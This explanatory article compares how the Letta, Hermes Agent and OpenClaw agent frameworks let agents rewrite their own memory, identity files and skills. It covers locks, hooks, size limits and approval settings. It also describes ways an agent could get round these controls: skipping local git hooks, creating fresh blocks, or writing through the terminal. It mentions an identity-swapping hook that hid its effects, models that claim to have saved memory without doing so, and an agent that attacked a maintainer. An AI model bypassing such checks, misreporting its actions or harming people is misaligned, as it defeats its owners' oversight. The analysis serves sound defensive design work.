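# How open-source agent frameworks let agents rewrite their own memory, identity files and skills

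## What it means for an agent to write its own instructions

An agent runtime is a program that runs a language model in a loop, gives it tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and assembles the text the model receives on each turn. Some of that text is the user's latest message, and much of the rest comes from files or database records that the runtime keeps between conversations, such as notes about the user, a description of the agent's character, and instructions for recurring tasks. In several open-source runtimes, the agent can use its tools to edit some of these files or records, which changes the text that will appear in its own later prompts.

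Letta, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each handle this differently. Letta is a company and an agent framework that grew out of MemGPT, a 2023 research system. Hermes Agent comes from Nous Research, a developer of open language models, and people use it in a terminal or through messaging apps such as Telegram. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and answers through chat channels. Its README describes it as a personal, single-user assistant.

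### How stored text becomes a prompt

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, and its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change with use. The runtime therefore has to put anything specific to one user or project in the prompt. Letta describes this step as compiling. Each time the runtime calls the model, it builds the context window (all the text the model can take in at once) from the current contents of the database.

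Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* describes the order of Hermes Agent's prompt. The agent's identity and guidance on using tools come first, followed by project instructions, such as a file that names the command for running tests. The later sections contain a list of available skills, the agent's saved notes, a profile of the user, and details such as the date and the model's name. OpenClaw works in much the same way. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the runtime writes fixed sections on tools and safety, then appends the owner's files under the heading Project Context.

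Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the model doesn't choose whether to read OpenClaw's identity file, because the file is already in the prompt when the model starts its turn. Bau Lab also notes that the person maintaining such an agent doesn't need to compile or deploy anything. Saving a Markdown file is enough to change how the agent behaves.

An edit outlasts the conversation that produced it because the file stays on disk and the runtime loads it again in the next session. Unlike training, the edit doesn't change the model's weights. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state," so deleting the line removes its influence from future prompts.

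An agent also loses anything that nobody writes down. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* includes a troubleshooting guide for users whose agent said it would remember something and then didn't. Usually, the model wrote something like "I've added that to my memory" without calling the tool that saves it. Local models with fewer than roughly 30 billion parameters often do this.

Runtimes also differ in how soon a saved edit reaches the model, mostly because of cost. Model providers can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt opens with the same text as the last one. A change near the top of the prompt prevents that reuse. Hermes Agent therefore takes a snapshot of memory at the start of a session and keeps it unchanged, even while the agent writes new entries to disk. Letta and OpenClaw pick up changes on later turns.

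Some edits don't reach every model call. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw can hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate run with a shorter prompt. Hermes Agent leaves the identity file out of that prompt, and OpenClaw leaves out the identity and memory files.

### Memory, identity files and skills

Memory is text about the user, the environment and past work. It might record that a server uses an unusual port, or that the user writes Python and dislikes long explanations. The runtime loads the most important part automatically, and the agent can search for the rest.

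An identity file describes the agent's tone, its values and how blunt it should be. Many projects call this file SOUL.md, while Letta uses the label "persona." It loads at the start of a session, usually near the top of the prompt, and applies to every task. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends keeping the file short and filling it with things that change how the agent feels to talk to.

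A skill is a folder containing an instruction file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. The instructions describe a procedure, such as how to review code or prepare a release. The prompt includes only each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full file when a skill fits the task. This lets an agent have many skills without loading all their instructions on every turn, though each description still takes up some room in the prompt.

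| | Letta | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | human.md and other top-level files, loaded every turn | MEMORY.md and USER.md, copied into the prompt at session start | MEMORY.md and USER.md, loaded at session start and refreshed on later turns; daily notes mostly through search |
| Identity file | persona.md, loaded every turn | SOUL.md, first in the prompt, loaded at session start | SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, loaded every session |
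| Skills | A folder inside the agent's memory repository | A list in the prompt; full text on demand | A list in the prompt; full text on demand |

The boundaries between these categories are firmer in some runtimes than in others. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* treats SOUL.md and the user profile as separate systems that never feed each other. In Letta, the persona and the notes on the user are both memory blocks, which Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes as labelled pieces of text that are always in the prompt. "Persona" and "human" are two popular labels. The newer file-based version, which Letta's *MemFS* documents, still keeps the persona and the notes on the user together in one repository, with the agent's skills in a subfolder.

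Configuration files are a boundary case. They hold settings for the runtime's code, and most of their contents never reach the model as prose. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* keeps the main configuration file outside the folder that holds the agent's memory and identity. But some settings are effectively prompt text. For example, an administrator of Hermes Agent can use the configuration file to add a paragraph of instructions for a single messaging platform.

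Settings in an agent's configuration file often determine which of its edits need permission. The Hermes Agent setting that makes a person approve memory changes is one line in such a file, so whoever can edit the file can switch off the check. OpenClaw instead protects specific settings. In version 2026.5.7, it gave the agent a tool for changing its configuration, but the tool blocks changes to two settings that govern how the agent executes commands. A complete account of what an agent may rewrite therefore has to include its settings as well as its prose.

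### Where the idea came from

Agents began editing their own memory and writing their own skills in 2023. Packer and colleagues built MemGPT, a chat agent that could edit two blocks of its prompt, one about the user and one about itself (the persona block). As Letta explains, if the agent claimed to like vanilla ice cream, it could write that into the persona block and give the same answer later. Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing small programs. It saved working programs in a library and retrieved them for later tasks. Voyager's skills were code, whereas today's are mainly written instructions in the SKILL.md format that Anthropic introduced.

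All three runtimes now use that format, and Letta's *Context Repositories* compares the descriptions at the top of its memory files to the ones in SKILL.md. This has made the text portable. Nous Research provides a migration script that copies an OpenClaw user's identity file and skills into Hermes Agent and converts the memory files. OpenClaw can also import memory from Hermes Agent. An agent's edits can therefore survive a move to another runtime, where a different project's rules apply.

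### Five questions to ask of any policy

Five questions are enough to describe most policies on self-editing.

1. Which text may the agent change? Letta lets developers decide block by block. Hermes Agent has different rules for different files.
2. What is the default? Most users never alter a setting, so the state in which the software ships matters more than the options it offers. Hermes Agent can hold memory edits for approval, but ships with that feature off.
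3. Who approves an edit? It may be a person, another run of the model, or nobody. The word "review" can mislead here. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* offers an option called "Agent reviews before applying," in which the agent checks proposed memory updates in a second background conversation. The user gets no say.
4. What enforces the rule? The runtime's code may refuse an edit, or the prompt may merely ask the agent not to make it.
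5. Can someone undo the edit? Letta records every memory edit in git, a version-control system, so earlier wording stays available. Hermes Agent archives a skill when the user deletes it through the learning timeline, but removes a memory entry outright. OpenClaw sets up a git repository for a new workspace if git is installed, and leaves the timing of commits to the owner's instructions and conventions.

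The question about enforcement is the easiest to get wrong, because a rule in code and a request in a prompt can look alike in documentation. A rule in code applies whatever the model outputs. For example, when a Letta developer marks a block as read-only, the agent cannot update it. When a new entry would push Hermes Agent's memory past its size limit, the memory tool returns an error and saves nothing.

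In the *SOUL.md template*, the identity file it supplies to new users, OpenClaw invites the agent to update the file as it develops, and adds: "If you change this file, tell the user." A model that follows instructions well will probably honour this request most of the time, but the request cannot stop the model from editing the file without telling the user. OpenClaw's system-prompt documentation describes the safety guidance in the prompt as advisory, and refers operators who need hard limits to tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment).

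OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents may edit AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions. A table in *Memory architecture* lists who writes what, and its entry for AGENTS.md is "Human only." But OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the starting text for that file, instructs an agent that has learned a lesson to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill, and encourages it to add its own conventions and rules. Since the template is what reaches the model, "Human only" is better read as a design intention than as a description of what agents do.

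Even when code enforces a rule, the rule may cover only one way of editing the file. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes a background process that moves useful notes into long-term memory and drops any candidate that came from an untrusted source. That check runs in code, outside the model's control, but it doesn't prevent a tool with the necessary file access from writing to the same memory file directly.

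### Following "prefer short answers" through three runtimes

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Prefer short answers." For the rest of that conversation, how the instruction is stored hardly matters, because the model can act on it from the message history. Storage methods differ in what happens to the instruction after the conversation ends.

In Letta, an agent would naturally save a request for concise answers in its text about the user. Letta's sample prompt has a "human" block recording that a software engineer named Alice prefers concise answers. In the file-based system, the agent would add a similar line to human.md and commit the change to its repository. The user can prompt this with the /remember command, but the agent still picks the file, and it could reasonably treat brevity as part of its own style and choose persona.md instead. No person approves the edit. The runtime loads both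 files on every turn, so the line takes effect on the next turn, and it also applies in the agent's other conversations. If the agent saves nothing at the time, a background subagent may still find the request when it reviews recent conversations, provided the user has that feature running.

Hermes Agent would normally put the preference in USER.md. The model calls the memory tool, names the user profile as the target and adds an entry such as "User prefers short answers." The tool scans the entry for suspicious patterns and, by default, writes it to disk immediately without requiring approval. If the user has turned approval on, the terminal version prompts them immediately, while on messaging platforms the entry waits in a queue.

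Saving the new line doesn't change the system prompt right away. The line appears at the start of the next session, or earlier if the runtime rebuilds the prompt after compressing a long conversation. In a terminal this delay is short, because each launch begins a new session. On Telegram one session can run for weeks, and Nous Research advises users to start a new one at natural breaks. This process never changes SOUL.md. A user who wants brevity to be part of the agent's character edits that file directly.

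Nous Research's documentation isn't entirely consistent about which file to use. It assigns communication preferences to USER.md, but one of its sample prompts lists a preference for concise responses among the agent's general notes. If the user had asked for short answers only in code reviews, the prompt's default guidance would steer the agent towards a skill, because memory is meant for facts that apply to every session.

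OpenClaw has the most places where a preference could be stored. OpenClaw's *User model* assigns stable preferences to USER.md, written as commands, so the entry would read "Prefer short answers" rather than "The user likes short answers." The agent edits the file, and the runtime loads the change on later turns of the same session. But the default instructions also allow an agent told to "remember this" to put the information in the day's notes. Only today's and yesterday's notes load automatically, and only when the user starts afresh with a reset command. After that, the preference reaches the agent only if a search finds it or the background process promotes it to a permanent file. The preference could also go in the identity file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's personality guide lists brevity among the things that belong there, and includes a prompt the user can give the agent to have it rewrite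 the file and make brevity mandatory.

Wherever the line is placed, it influences the model but doesn't bind it. OpenClaw phrases preferences as commands because of PrefEval, a benchmark on which models followed a stated preference much less reliably as the conversation grew longer. This phrasing is meant to make the expected behaviour explicit, but the model can still ramble.

The user may also change their mind and ask for more detail. In Letta, the agent commits a new version, and the old wording stays in the repository's history. In Hermes Agent, it patches the entry, and the next session starts with the new text. OpenClaw's documentation particularly warns against leaving both versions active, citing evidence from another benchmark, HorizonBench, that systems often keep applying the preference a user stated first. But the documentation is inconsistent about the remedy. The user-model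 page keeps the old line next to the new one and marks it as superseded, while the default instructions have the agent replace the line and keep any useful history in the daily notes.

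## Memory that the agent edits: read-only fields and size limits

In Letta, a user's preference such as "Prefer short answers" and a company's rules on customer data may sit in the same kind of memory block, open to the same editing tools. Losing the preference will annoy the user, but overwriting the rules could do real harm. Letta has given developers two controls over these blocks. A read-only field stops the agent from editing a block, and a size limit caps the block's length. Both controls date from when Letta kept memory in a database, and Letta reworked them in 2026 when it moved memory into files.

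### Writable by default

Each of MemGPT's two editable blocks had a character limit, which Letta says kept any one topic from taking more than its share of the context window. Letta's later blocks also have limits, and the runtime prints each block's character count beside its text so the model can see how much room it has before it writes. In Letta's sample prompt, the persona block is listed as using 128 of 5,000 characters.

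Agents edit blocks with tools that append a line, replace a phrase or rewrite the whole block. These tools work on every block unless the developer has set its `read_only` field to true, in which case only the developer can change the text.

Letta gives a fairly narrow reason for this field. Several agents can attach the same block, such as a description of their organisation, and its text then appears in each agent's prompt. A careless edit by one agent changes the instructions of all the others. The developer may want the agents to read the block without being able to make "potentially destructive changes" to it.

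Shared blocks can also lose edits. When a program sets a block's value through Letta's API, the new value replaces the entire text, so if two programs write at about the same time, the later write overwrites the earlier one. For example, if an agent adds a rule to a shared policy block while a script is copying in an older version of the policy, the agent's rule disappears, and neither the agent nor the script gets an error. Letta recommends read-only blocks for this case too, because they stop agents from writing, though programs can still overwrite each other's changes.

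The server's code enforces the lock. The Commonplace project, which keeps notes on the design of agent memory systems, reviewed that code in *Letta*, last checked on 30 May 2026. The review found that the component that carries out the agent's memory commands refuses edits to read-only blocks. The prompt also marks those blocks as read-only. According to the review, the component can reject a malformed command or a forbidden target, but it leaves the model to judge whether a new line in an open block is true or worth keeping.

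### Control over the set of blocks

For most of Letta's history, the developer chose which blocks an agent had, and the agent could edit only their contents. That changed in late September 2025, when Letta added support for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adopted a memory tool designed by Anthropic. The forum post *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the memory omni-tool in Letta* describes the problem the tool was meant to solve. An agent that kept misusing its tools might work out guidelines for itself, but if no block existed for them, it had to put them in an unsuitable one or lose them. With the new tool, it could create a block for them, either at the user's suggestion or on its own initiative.

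The tool also let agents keep notes under path-like names, such as /notes/letta, and view them without permanently loading them into the prompt. The post presents all this as a step towards self-improving agents that now control their own "shape".

This weakened both of the older controls, though the post doesn't discuss it. A read-only field protects only one block, so an agent that can't edit the policy block can still create a second block with its own summary of the policy, and the model will then read both. The size limit also applied to each block separately, so an agent that had filled one could create another. An agent that is only trying to be helpful will naturally write somewhere else when it finds a block locked or full.

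### Memory as files under version control

Letta moved agent memory into files in Letta Code, its agent program for the user's own computer. It develops Letta Code separately from the Letta server, which stores agents and answers API calls. According to Letta's *Changelog*, version 0.14.0 introduced the memory filesystem, or MemFS, as an experiment, and 0.14.1 turned it on for new agents. Version 0.15.0 put the files under git, and version 0.27.21 made MemFS mandatory.

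The changelog gives no dates, but 0.14.0 also introduced a built-in skill for keeping the memory files in sync. The skill directory skills.sh first recorded that skill on 3 February 2026, so the file version was public by then.

Letta's announcement gives two main reasons for the change. First, when memory is stored in ordinary files, an agent can work on it with everything available in a terminal, including standard search commands and scripts that reorganise its notes. Second, git lets several subagents work on memory at once by giving each its own working copy and merging the results. Previously, an agent learning from a long history had to go through it in sequence, because nothing coordinated simultaneous writes.

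In a later strategy statement, Letta announced that it would remove older server tools such as `core_memory_replace` in favour of plain file operations. "To avoid inhibiting frontier capabilities," it also deprecated "tool rules," which were fixed constraints that developers could place on an agent's actions. Letta had designed the old tools for agents that could do only a limited range of things, and it now wanted agents to have general use of a computer.

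Letta Code 0.19.0 added a new dedicated memory tool that writes to the git-backed files, and 0.19.4 restored it to the default tools. In the database version, every edit passed through a memory tool, so the server could check the read-only field there. But an agent with a text editor and a terminal can change the git-backed files without the memory tool, so Letta moved the check to the commit, the step in which git records a change.

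### How the commit check protects text

Each memory file starts with a short header of named fields. The agent may edit the file on disk with whatever tool it likes, but the edit takes effect only after a commit. Just before git makes the commit, it runs a script known as a pre-commit hook, which Letta Code installs in the memory repository. Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, the text of the built-in skill, sets out what the hook checks:

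- Every file must have a header with a non-empty description.
- The header may not contain unknown fields.
- The agent may not add, remove or change the `read_only` field. Only the server or the user sets it.
- The agent may not modify a file whose header has `read_only: true` at all.

If a commit breaks one of these rules, the hook blocks it and prints which file broke which rule. The agent can then correct the file and commit again.

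The rule about the text depends on the rule about the field, because an agent that could change the field could unlock a file in one commit and rewrite it in the next. The reason for the ban on adding the field is less obvious, and Letta doesn't explain it. One effect is that an agent can't lock its own notes. This is useful because a background subagent may later need to correct them, and the same hook would block its edits if they were locked.

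The hook is a local script on the same machine where the agent has a shell, and Git lets whoever is committing skip pre-commit hooks. The skill describes the hook as a way to prevent pushes "that the server would reject," which implies a second check when the agent sends its commits to Letta's cloud. That check matters more because the agent can't tamper with it from its own machine. But Letta's documentation for the earlier file layout also describes agents that run entirely locally and commit to a repository on the user's computer, with no need for a remote copy. For them the hook seems to be the only barrier. It will catch honest mistakes, which are probably most of the cases, but it wouldn't stop a model that tried to bypass it.

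The written rules also leave it unclear whether an agent may delete a locked file. They forbid modifying one, and deletion may well count as modification. The skill shows how to remove a block by deleting its file, with the persona file as the example. After the commit and push, Letta detaches the block from the agent.

Version control weakens the case for locking text. If the server holds newer changes, git refuses the push, and the agent has to pull them and resolve any conflict. This makes the silent overwriting that Letta warned about with shared blocks much less likely. In a later version of the skill, Letta Code sets a separate git identity for each agent, so the log attributes commits to the agent rather than to the person whose computer it runs on. Letta says users can read the history, compare versions, and edit files such as persona.md directly in the web app.

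All of this helps only after a bad edit. If an agent deletes half of a policy file, the old text stays in the history and a user who notices can restore it, but until then the agent works from the damaged version on every turn. A lock prevents such edits, and for a file of safety rules most developers would presumably want both a lock and a history.

### Whether the lock survives in the current layout

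The skill's rules apply to a layout that keeps always-loaded files in a folder called `system/`. Letta has since introduced a second layout, MemFS v2, which loads the files at the top of the repository instead. New cloud agents have used it since Letta Code 0.32.18, while older agents keep the `system/` folder.

It's unclear whether `read_only` still works in the new layout. Letta's current MemFS guide shows a header with a name and a description, and doesn't mention locking. Letta's *Memory*, the equivalent page for developers who create agents from code, has them supply a label and a value for each memory entry, with no read-only option. A newer version of the syncing skill, in skills.sh's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, tells the agent to check which layout it has before editing anything.

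There is also some evidence that the field remains, even though the guide no longer mentions it. The changelog records no removal, the documentation for blocks still describes the field, and the Commonplace review found in May 2026 that the server wrote the read-only setting into the header of each file it stored. The lock could still have stopped working without anyone noticing, so a developer who depends on it can test it by trying a forbidden commit on a newly created agent.

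Letta also restricts writes according to which process is making them. Version 0.23.9 added a guard against one agent changing another's memory. Version 0.25.7 confined the file tools of memory subagents to memory work. Version 0.27.17 enforced the separation between agents with an operating-system sandbox, on by default. Five releases later, Letta made the sandbox optional for agents in general but kept it on for the subagents that maintain memory.

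These measures limit the damage a confused or compromised process can do to someone else's files. They don't stop an agent from rewriting its own files, which agents are supposed to do in Letta's design.

### Size limits: dropped from the server, added to the client

Letta adopted seemingly opposite policies on memory size in two different products within a single year.

| Release | Product | Change |
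|---|---|---|
| 0.16.6 | Letta server | Raises the default limit for a block from 20,000 to 100,000 characters |
| 0.16.7 (31 March 2026) | Letta server | Stops enforcing block limits |
| 0.19.7 (about March 2026) | Letta Code | Makes the limit field in a file's header optional; drops fixed targets for the number and size of files from its setup instructions |
| 0.31.6 (later in 2026) | Letta Code | Enforces configurable memory limits |
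| 0.32.0 (later in 2026) | Letta Code | Enforces a memory budget by default in the new layout |

The date for Letta Code 0.19.7 is an estimate. The release just before it and server release 0.16.7 both added support for a new model, MiniMax 2.7, so they probably came out within weeks of each other.

In the notes for server release 0.16.7, Letta (2026) listed its decision to stop enforcing block size limits as a breaking change, one that could disrupt existing users. "Blocks can now grow freely," Letta wrote, so anyone who relied on the limits to cap the cost of each turn would have to manage block size some other way. Letta gave no reason for the change in the notes.

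The surrounding changes suggest a reason. The same two releases raised the server's default context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a full block took up about 5,000 tokens under the old limit, or 16% of the old window, and about 25,000 under the new limit, or 20% of the new window. So the first change roughly kept the block's share of the window, while the second no longer tied the limit to a fixed share. According to the notes, Letta also removed the limit check from the code that synchronises git-backed memory. One guess is that an oversized file was causing the synchronisation to fail and Letta preferred a large block to a lost edit, which would be sensible.

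Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem*, an older text of the built-in skill, required every memory file to have a limit in its header, and the hook rejected a commit if any file lacked one. The later text requires only the description. By the time Letta wrote its guide to the `system/` layout, it called the limit an "optional legacy character cap."

With hard limits gone, Letta relied on maintenance. When it announced git-backed memory, it had already acknowledged that memories "inevitably become less organized" over long use, and had offered a defragmentation skill. The skill makes a backup, then starts a subagent that splits large files, merges duplicates and aims for 15 to 25 focused files. Letta Code 0.19.8 added a `/doctor` command that audits where things are stored and how many tokens they use. Version 0.24.3 added a report on the size of the always-loaded files. The documentation recommends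 this report for "spotting bloat before it starts eating into your context window."

All of these work only if a user runs the command or the agent decides that its memory needs attention. A limit in code works without either. That may be why Letta brought limits back in versions 0.31.6 and 0.32.0, but the changelog doesn't include the reason or the size of the default budget.

The old limit counted the characters in a single block. The new one seems to cap the total text that Letta loads into every prompt. The changelog calls it a budget, and version 0.31.8 fixed an error in which memory token estimates had left out the core files of the new layout. If so, it's a better fit for agents that can create their own files, because splitting one long file into two no longer avoids the limit. The user also pays for that total on each turn.

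Letta's cloud service also limits storage, but this barely restricts the size of the prompt. The free plan allows 5 MiB for each memory repository, excluding git history. That much plain English text is more than a million tokens, around ten times the server's default context window. The limit is meant to keep datasets and media files out of memory.

The runtime can also bloat the system prompt. Server release 0.16.7 included three separate fixes for a fault that had been duplicating the list of available skills there. A limit on what the agent may write wouldn't have prevented this.

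### Hermes Agent's small files and fixed snapshot

Hermes Agent enforces size limits more strictly. Its memory tool rejects any entry that would push MEMORY.md or USER.md over its limit, so an agent with a full file must shorten or delete an older entry before saving a new one.

So Hermes Agent makes the model choose what to keep when it writes to memory, while Letta, in the months without limits, let the agent add notes freely and left cleanup for later. Under a tight cap, the agent rewrites its notes often and can lose an important detail each time, a problem that later experiments have measured. Without a cap, stale lines stay mixed in with useful ones, and the model has to read all of them on every turn.

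Hermes Agent also delays the effect of an edit, because it keeps its snapshot of memory fixed during a session to save on model calls. Memory comes before the conversation in the prompt, so if the runtime updated it in place, the provider would have to process the whole conversation again. The saving therefore grows with the length of the session. In a session that has run for weeks on Telegram, adding one line to memory could require reprocessing a lot of text.

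Letta's developers treat the same delay as a fault. Since server release 0.16.7, the runtime has rebuilt the prompt when a block is edited through the API, so there is "no more stale context," according to the release notes. Letta Code also has a `/recompile` command for refreshing the prompt by hand. Letta's agents can therefore use a correction sooner, but the runtime has to repeat some computation.

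Because of the snapshot, a false or foolish entry normally can't influence the session in which the agent saved it, though Nous Research doesn't give this as a motive. A user who looks at the file in the meantime can delete the entry before it reaches a prompt, but few users will check that often. The delay also applies to good edits. If the agent corrects a wrong fact in the file, the old version stays in the system prompt, and the model has to rely on the conversation for the correct one. The snapshot is no substitute for holding memory writes for approval, which Hermes Agent offers as a separate option.

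### A locked persona among editable blocks

Ezra, the support agent that answers questions on Letta's forum and Discord server, shows how a read-only block works in practice. In the forum thread *How does memory work in Letta?*, a user asked whether Ezra's personality was just a prompt that kept changing, and Ezra replied by describing its own memory.

One read-only block, `persona_core`, holds Ezra's identity and purpose. Ezra attributes the contents to a person named Cameron. The other listed blocks hold working knowledge, such as `common_issues` for problems that users often report and `observations` for recurring themes. Ezra says it has a tool to create, delete and modify its blocks. By its account, when Cameron explained that Letta isn't a retrieval framework, it added the point to a block called `team_philosophy`. It also says it wrote a note on when shared memory is a good fit, after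 wrongly telling a user that Letta didn't suit their documentation project.

It's reasonable for the person responsible for the agent to decide what it's for, and for the agent to record what it learns on the job. But `team_philosophy` is in the prompt on every turn, just as `persona_core` is, so a sentence there about how the team thinks could easily change how Ezra answers. Locking one block keeps its text the same but doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave the same way.

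In the thread, a user complained that Ezra kept using the pattern "not just X, it's Y." Ezra agreed and replied that it was updating its "persona block" to avoid the pattern. If `persona_core` is read-only, Ezra can't have meant that block. It may have a second, editable persona block among the "dozen others" it mentions without naming, or it may have saved the note somewhere else and described the place loosely. It may also have saved nothing, since models sometimes announce a memory update without calling the tool. The thread shows only Ezra's replies and not its tool calls, so readers can't tell which happened. If an agent keeps its memory in files, Letta's git history would show whether it saved an edit and where.

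Ezra never says in the thread why `persona_core` is locked. The thread doesn't support the idea that somebody locked it because an earlier version of Ezra had rewritten itself into a different character. Ezra does describe its persona changing over time, but as an improvement under supervision. It was too formal at first, then it explained too much, and Cameron adjusted the guidance on tone.

Letta's documentation doesn't link read-only blocks to changes of personality either. It presents them as a way to prevent damage to text that agents need but shouldn't alter, especially text they share. Its advice on when to run `/doctor` does mention memory that has "drifted," but this refers to files that are in the wrong place or have grown too large.

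## Identity files: who may rewrite the agent's character

Most lines in an agent's memory record facts, such as which port a server uses. If a fact is wrong, the tasks that depend on it tend to fail and the user finds out. An identity file contains instructions for behavior, such as "have opinions" or "push back when necessary." They apply to every task, including ones their writer didn't foresee, and the model has to interpret them each time. A bad edit to this file may never cause an error, but it might make the agent a little more combative with everyone it deals with.

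Runtimes also give the file a prominent place in the prompt. Nous Research says that in Hermes Agent, SOUL.md completely replaces the built-in description of the agent, and the runtime adds no wording around it. OpenClaw's advice about SOUL.md is based partly on OpenAI's prompt guidance, which recommends putting tone and goals in the high-priority instructions. The same guidance recommends pinning and evaluating prompts, which is hard to do if the agent can rewrite the text at any time.

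### Hermes Agent: the user's file, but no lock

Nous Research's guide to Hermes Agent's files lists the agent as the writer of the two memory files and "You" as the writer of SOUL.md. Nous Research adds that the runtime creates a starter SOUL.md if there isn't one, and that "existing files are never overwritten."

When Hermes Agent's runtime creates the starter identity file, it won't replace one the user already has, but this rule doesn't prevent later changes. Whether the agent can make them depends on its tools. The memory tool writes only to MEMORY.md and USER.md, so an ordinary request to remember something doesn't change the agent's character. But Hermes Agent also has two general file tools, `write_file` and `patch`, and a terminal.

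Nous Research's *Security* lists what Hermes Agent's file tools are always blocked from writing to: login credentials such as SSH keys, the agent's own stores of secrets, and certain Windows device paths. SOUL.md is in the same folder as some of those secrets but doesn't fit any of these categories. Even config.yaml, the runtime's main settings file, is writable. So the agent can very probably rewrite SOUL.md with an ordinary file edit, without asking anyone. Nous Research doesn't confirm this directly, but a user could check by asking the agent to add a harmless line.

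An optional setting, `HERMES_WRITE_SAFE_ROOT`, confines the file tools to folders the user chooses. Setting it to a project folder should protect SOUL.md. Nous Research warns against doing this casually, because the agent also loses write access to its skills and scheduled jobs. The setting accepts several folders, so a user could presumably add the skills folder and still leave out SOUL.md.

This still doesn't cover the terminal. On the user's own machine, terminal commands run with the user's permissions and can overwrite files that the file tools are blocked from changing. Hermes Agent checks for dangerous commands before running them. Its published list of patterns includes writing to the secrets file in its home folder, but doesn't mention SOUL.md. Nous Research describes the write guards as a way to reduce accidental damage and recommends isolation for stronger protection.

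Nous Research already requires user approval before Hermes Agent can edit the SSH configuration file with its file tools, so that the write is "never silent." This is a compromise, because the file contains no private keys and is routinely edited, but some of its settings can run commands. The same approach would suit SOUL.md, which shouldn't contain secrets but influences everything the agent does.

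When a session starts, Hermes Agent scans SOUL.md for signs of prompt injection, meaning text planted to take control of the model. Because the scan looks for hostile instructions, it would probably let through a line the agent had chosen to add to make itself more stubborn.

People who move from OpenClaw with Nous Research's migration script may also bring over a conflicting rule. If their old SOUL.md started from OpenClaw's template, it probably still includes the sentence inviting the agent to update the file, and Hermes Agent puts the file's contents in the prompt verbatim. Unless the user deletes that sentence, the prompt will contradict Nous Research's documentation, and the agent seems to have the tools to edit the file.

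### OpenClaw: a file for the agent to "evolve"

OpenClaw invites the agent to edit SOUL.md because it treats the agent's character as part of its memory, something for the agent to learn and write down. Its template includes the lines "These files are your memory" and "This file is yours to evolve." Nous Research, by contrast, separates identity from memory.

SOUL.md is an ordinary file in OpenClaw's workspace, so the agent can edit it with its normal file tools. The only condition in the template is a request that the agent tell the user about the change. But in a security review of the skill *Agent Soul System*, ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, recommends treating changes to SOUL.md as policy changes and requiring the user's approval.

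OpenClaw has revised other parts of the template but not the sentences about editing the file, which are the same in two published copies. In one copy, OpenClaw tells the agent to be careful with emails, tweets and anything else public, and to ask when in doubt. In the copy in its main documentation, OpenClaw asks the agent to check before taking public actions "nobody asked for," and gives no general advice to ask when in doubt.

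The rewrite prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide lists eight changes, including stronger opinions and permission to swear. It ends with an instruction to save the new file, so the user has no chance to read it first. The user asks for the edit, but the model chooses most of the wording.

The model also chooses which rules to remove, because one of the eight changes is to delete every rule that "sounds corporate" or could appear in an employee handbook. The default SOUL.md contains rules about privacy and public actions, and a model could easily delete "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" as a handbook rule. A personality rewrite would not remove such rules if users kept them in AGENTS.md, where OpenClaw recommends putting operating rules.

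### Letta: the persona as an editable block

Letta's persona block is writable by default, like any other block, but it can be locked with the read-only field. Letta is the only one of the three frameworks with a documented lock for the persona text, though this may not hold in the newest file layout.

A thread on Letta's forum, *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, suggests how much a few sentences of persona can matter. It concerns sleep-time agents, which run in the background and maintain another agent's memory. Their default persona listed things they could do, such as consolidating memories and identifying patterns. A participant complained that agents with this persona were often "kind of lazy," and asked Ezra, Letta's support agent, for a better one. Ezra drafted a persona that turned these abilities into duties and required the agent to act on every session and make updates even when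 little had happened.

Both versions give the agent the same information about the user. The second would presumably lead it to make many more edits to the main agent's memory for as long as the persona stayed in place. Adding a single fact would rarely have such a broad effect.

The participant later asked for a note telling the sleep-time agent that it could update its own persona as it learned what was worth saving. Ezra agreed that the earlier drafts lacked this self-reflection. The change could help, because an agent that has watched many conversations may know better than its developer what the user needs. But a sleep-time agent already decides what another agent will remember, and the note would also let it revise the standards it uses to decide. If those standards got worse, the main agent's memory would too, and the user would have to trace the problem to a block belonging to the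 sleep-time agent.

### The "soul-evil" hook

In early 2026 OpenClaw shipped a hook that could change an agent's identity without editing SOUL.md. A hook is a small program that the runtime runs when a particular event occurs. According to Clawdbot's *SOUL Evil Hook*, which documents the feature under the project's earlier name, the hook could replace the text of SOUL.md with that of a second file, SOUL_EVIL.md, just before the runtime assembled the prompt. It did this at random or during a daily "purge window." The sample settings gave a 10% chance on each run, plus a 15-minute window starting at 9 p.m.

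The name and the purge window suggest the feature was a joke. It did nothing by default, and the owner had to enable the hook and write the second file. If that file was missing or empty, the runtime logged a warning and used the normal identity. Subagents were unaffected because they don't receive SOUL.md.

The hook never changed a file on disk, so its effects were hard to see. Someone who opened SOUL.md to find out why the agent was behaving strangely would have found the usual text, even if the model had received the other version. Locking SOUL.md or keeping its history in git wouldn't have helped either.

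The hook's documentation existed by 18 January 2026, the date on OpenClaw's *SOUL Evil Hook* (2026). OpenClaw (2026) removed the hook on 12 February in the commit *fix*, which also deleted its tests and its English and Chinese documentation. The release notes for version 2026.2.12 list the removal among the security fixes, in a single line with no explanation. The commit message adds only that the change closes issue 8776.

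The removal came a day after the date usually given for the matplotlib incident, in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer, but neither the release notes nor the commit links the two. Somebody had probably raised the matter before the incident, because GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and issue 8776 came nearly 6,000 places before the pull request that closed it.

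OpenClaw kept its general hook system and the three other bundled hooks. An owner can presumably still write a hook to swap identities, but OpenClaw no longer supplies one.

### The matplotlib case

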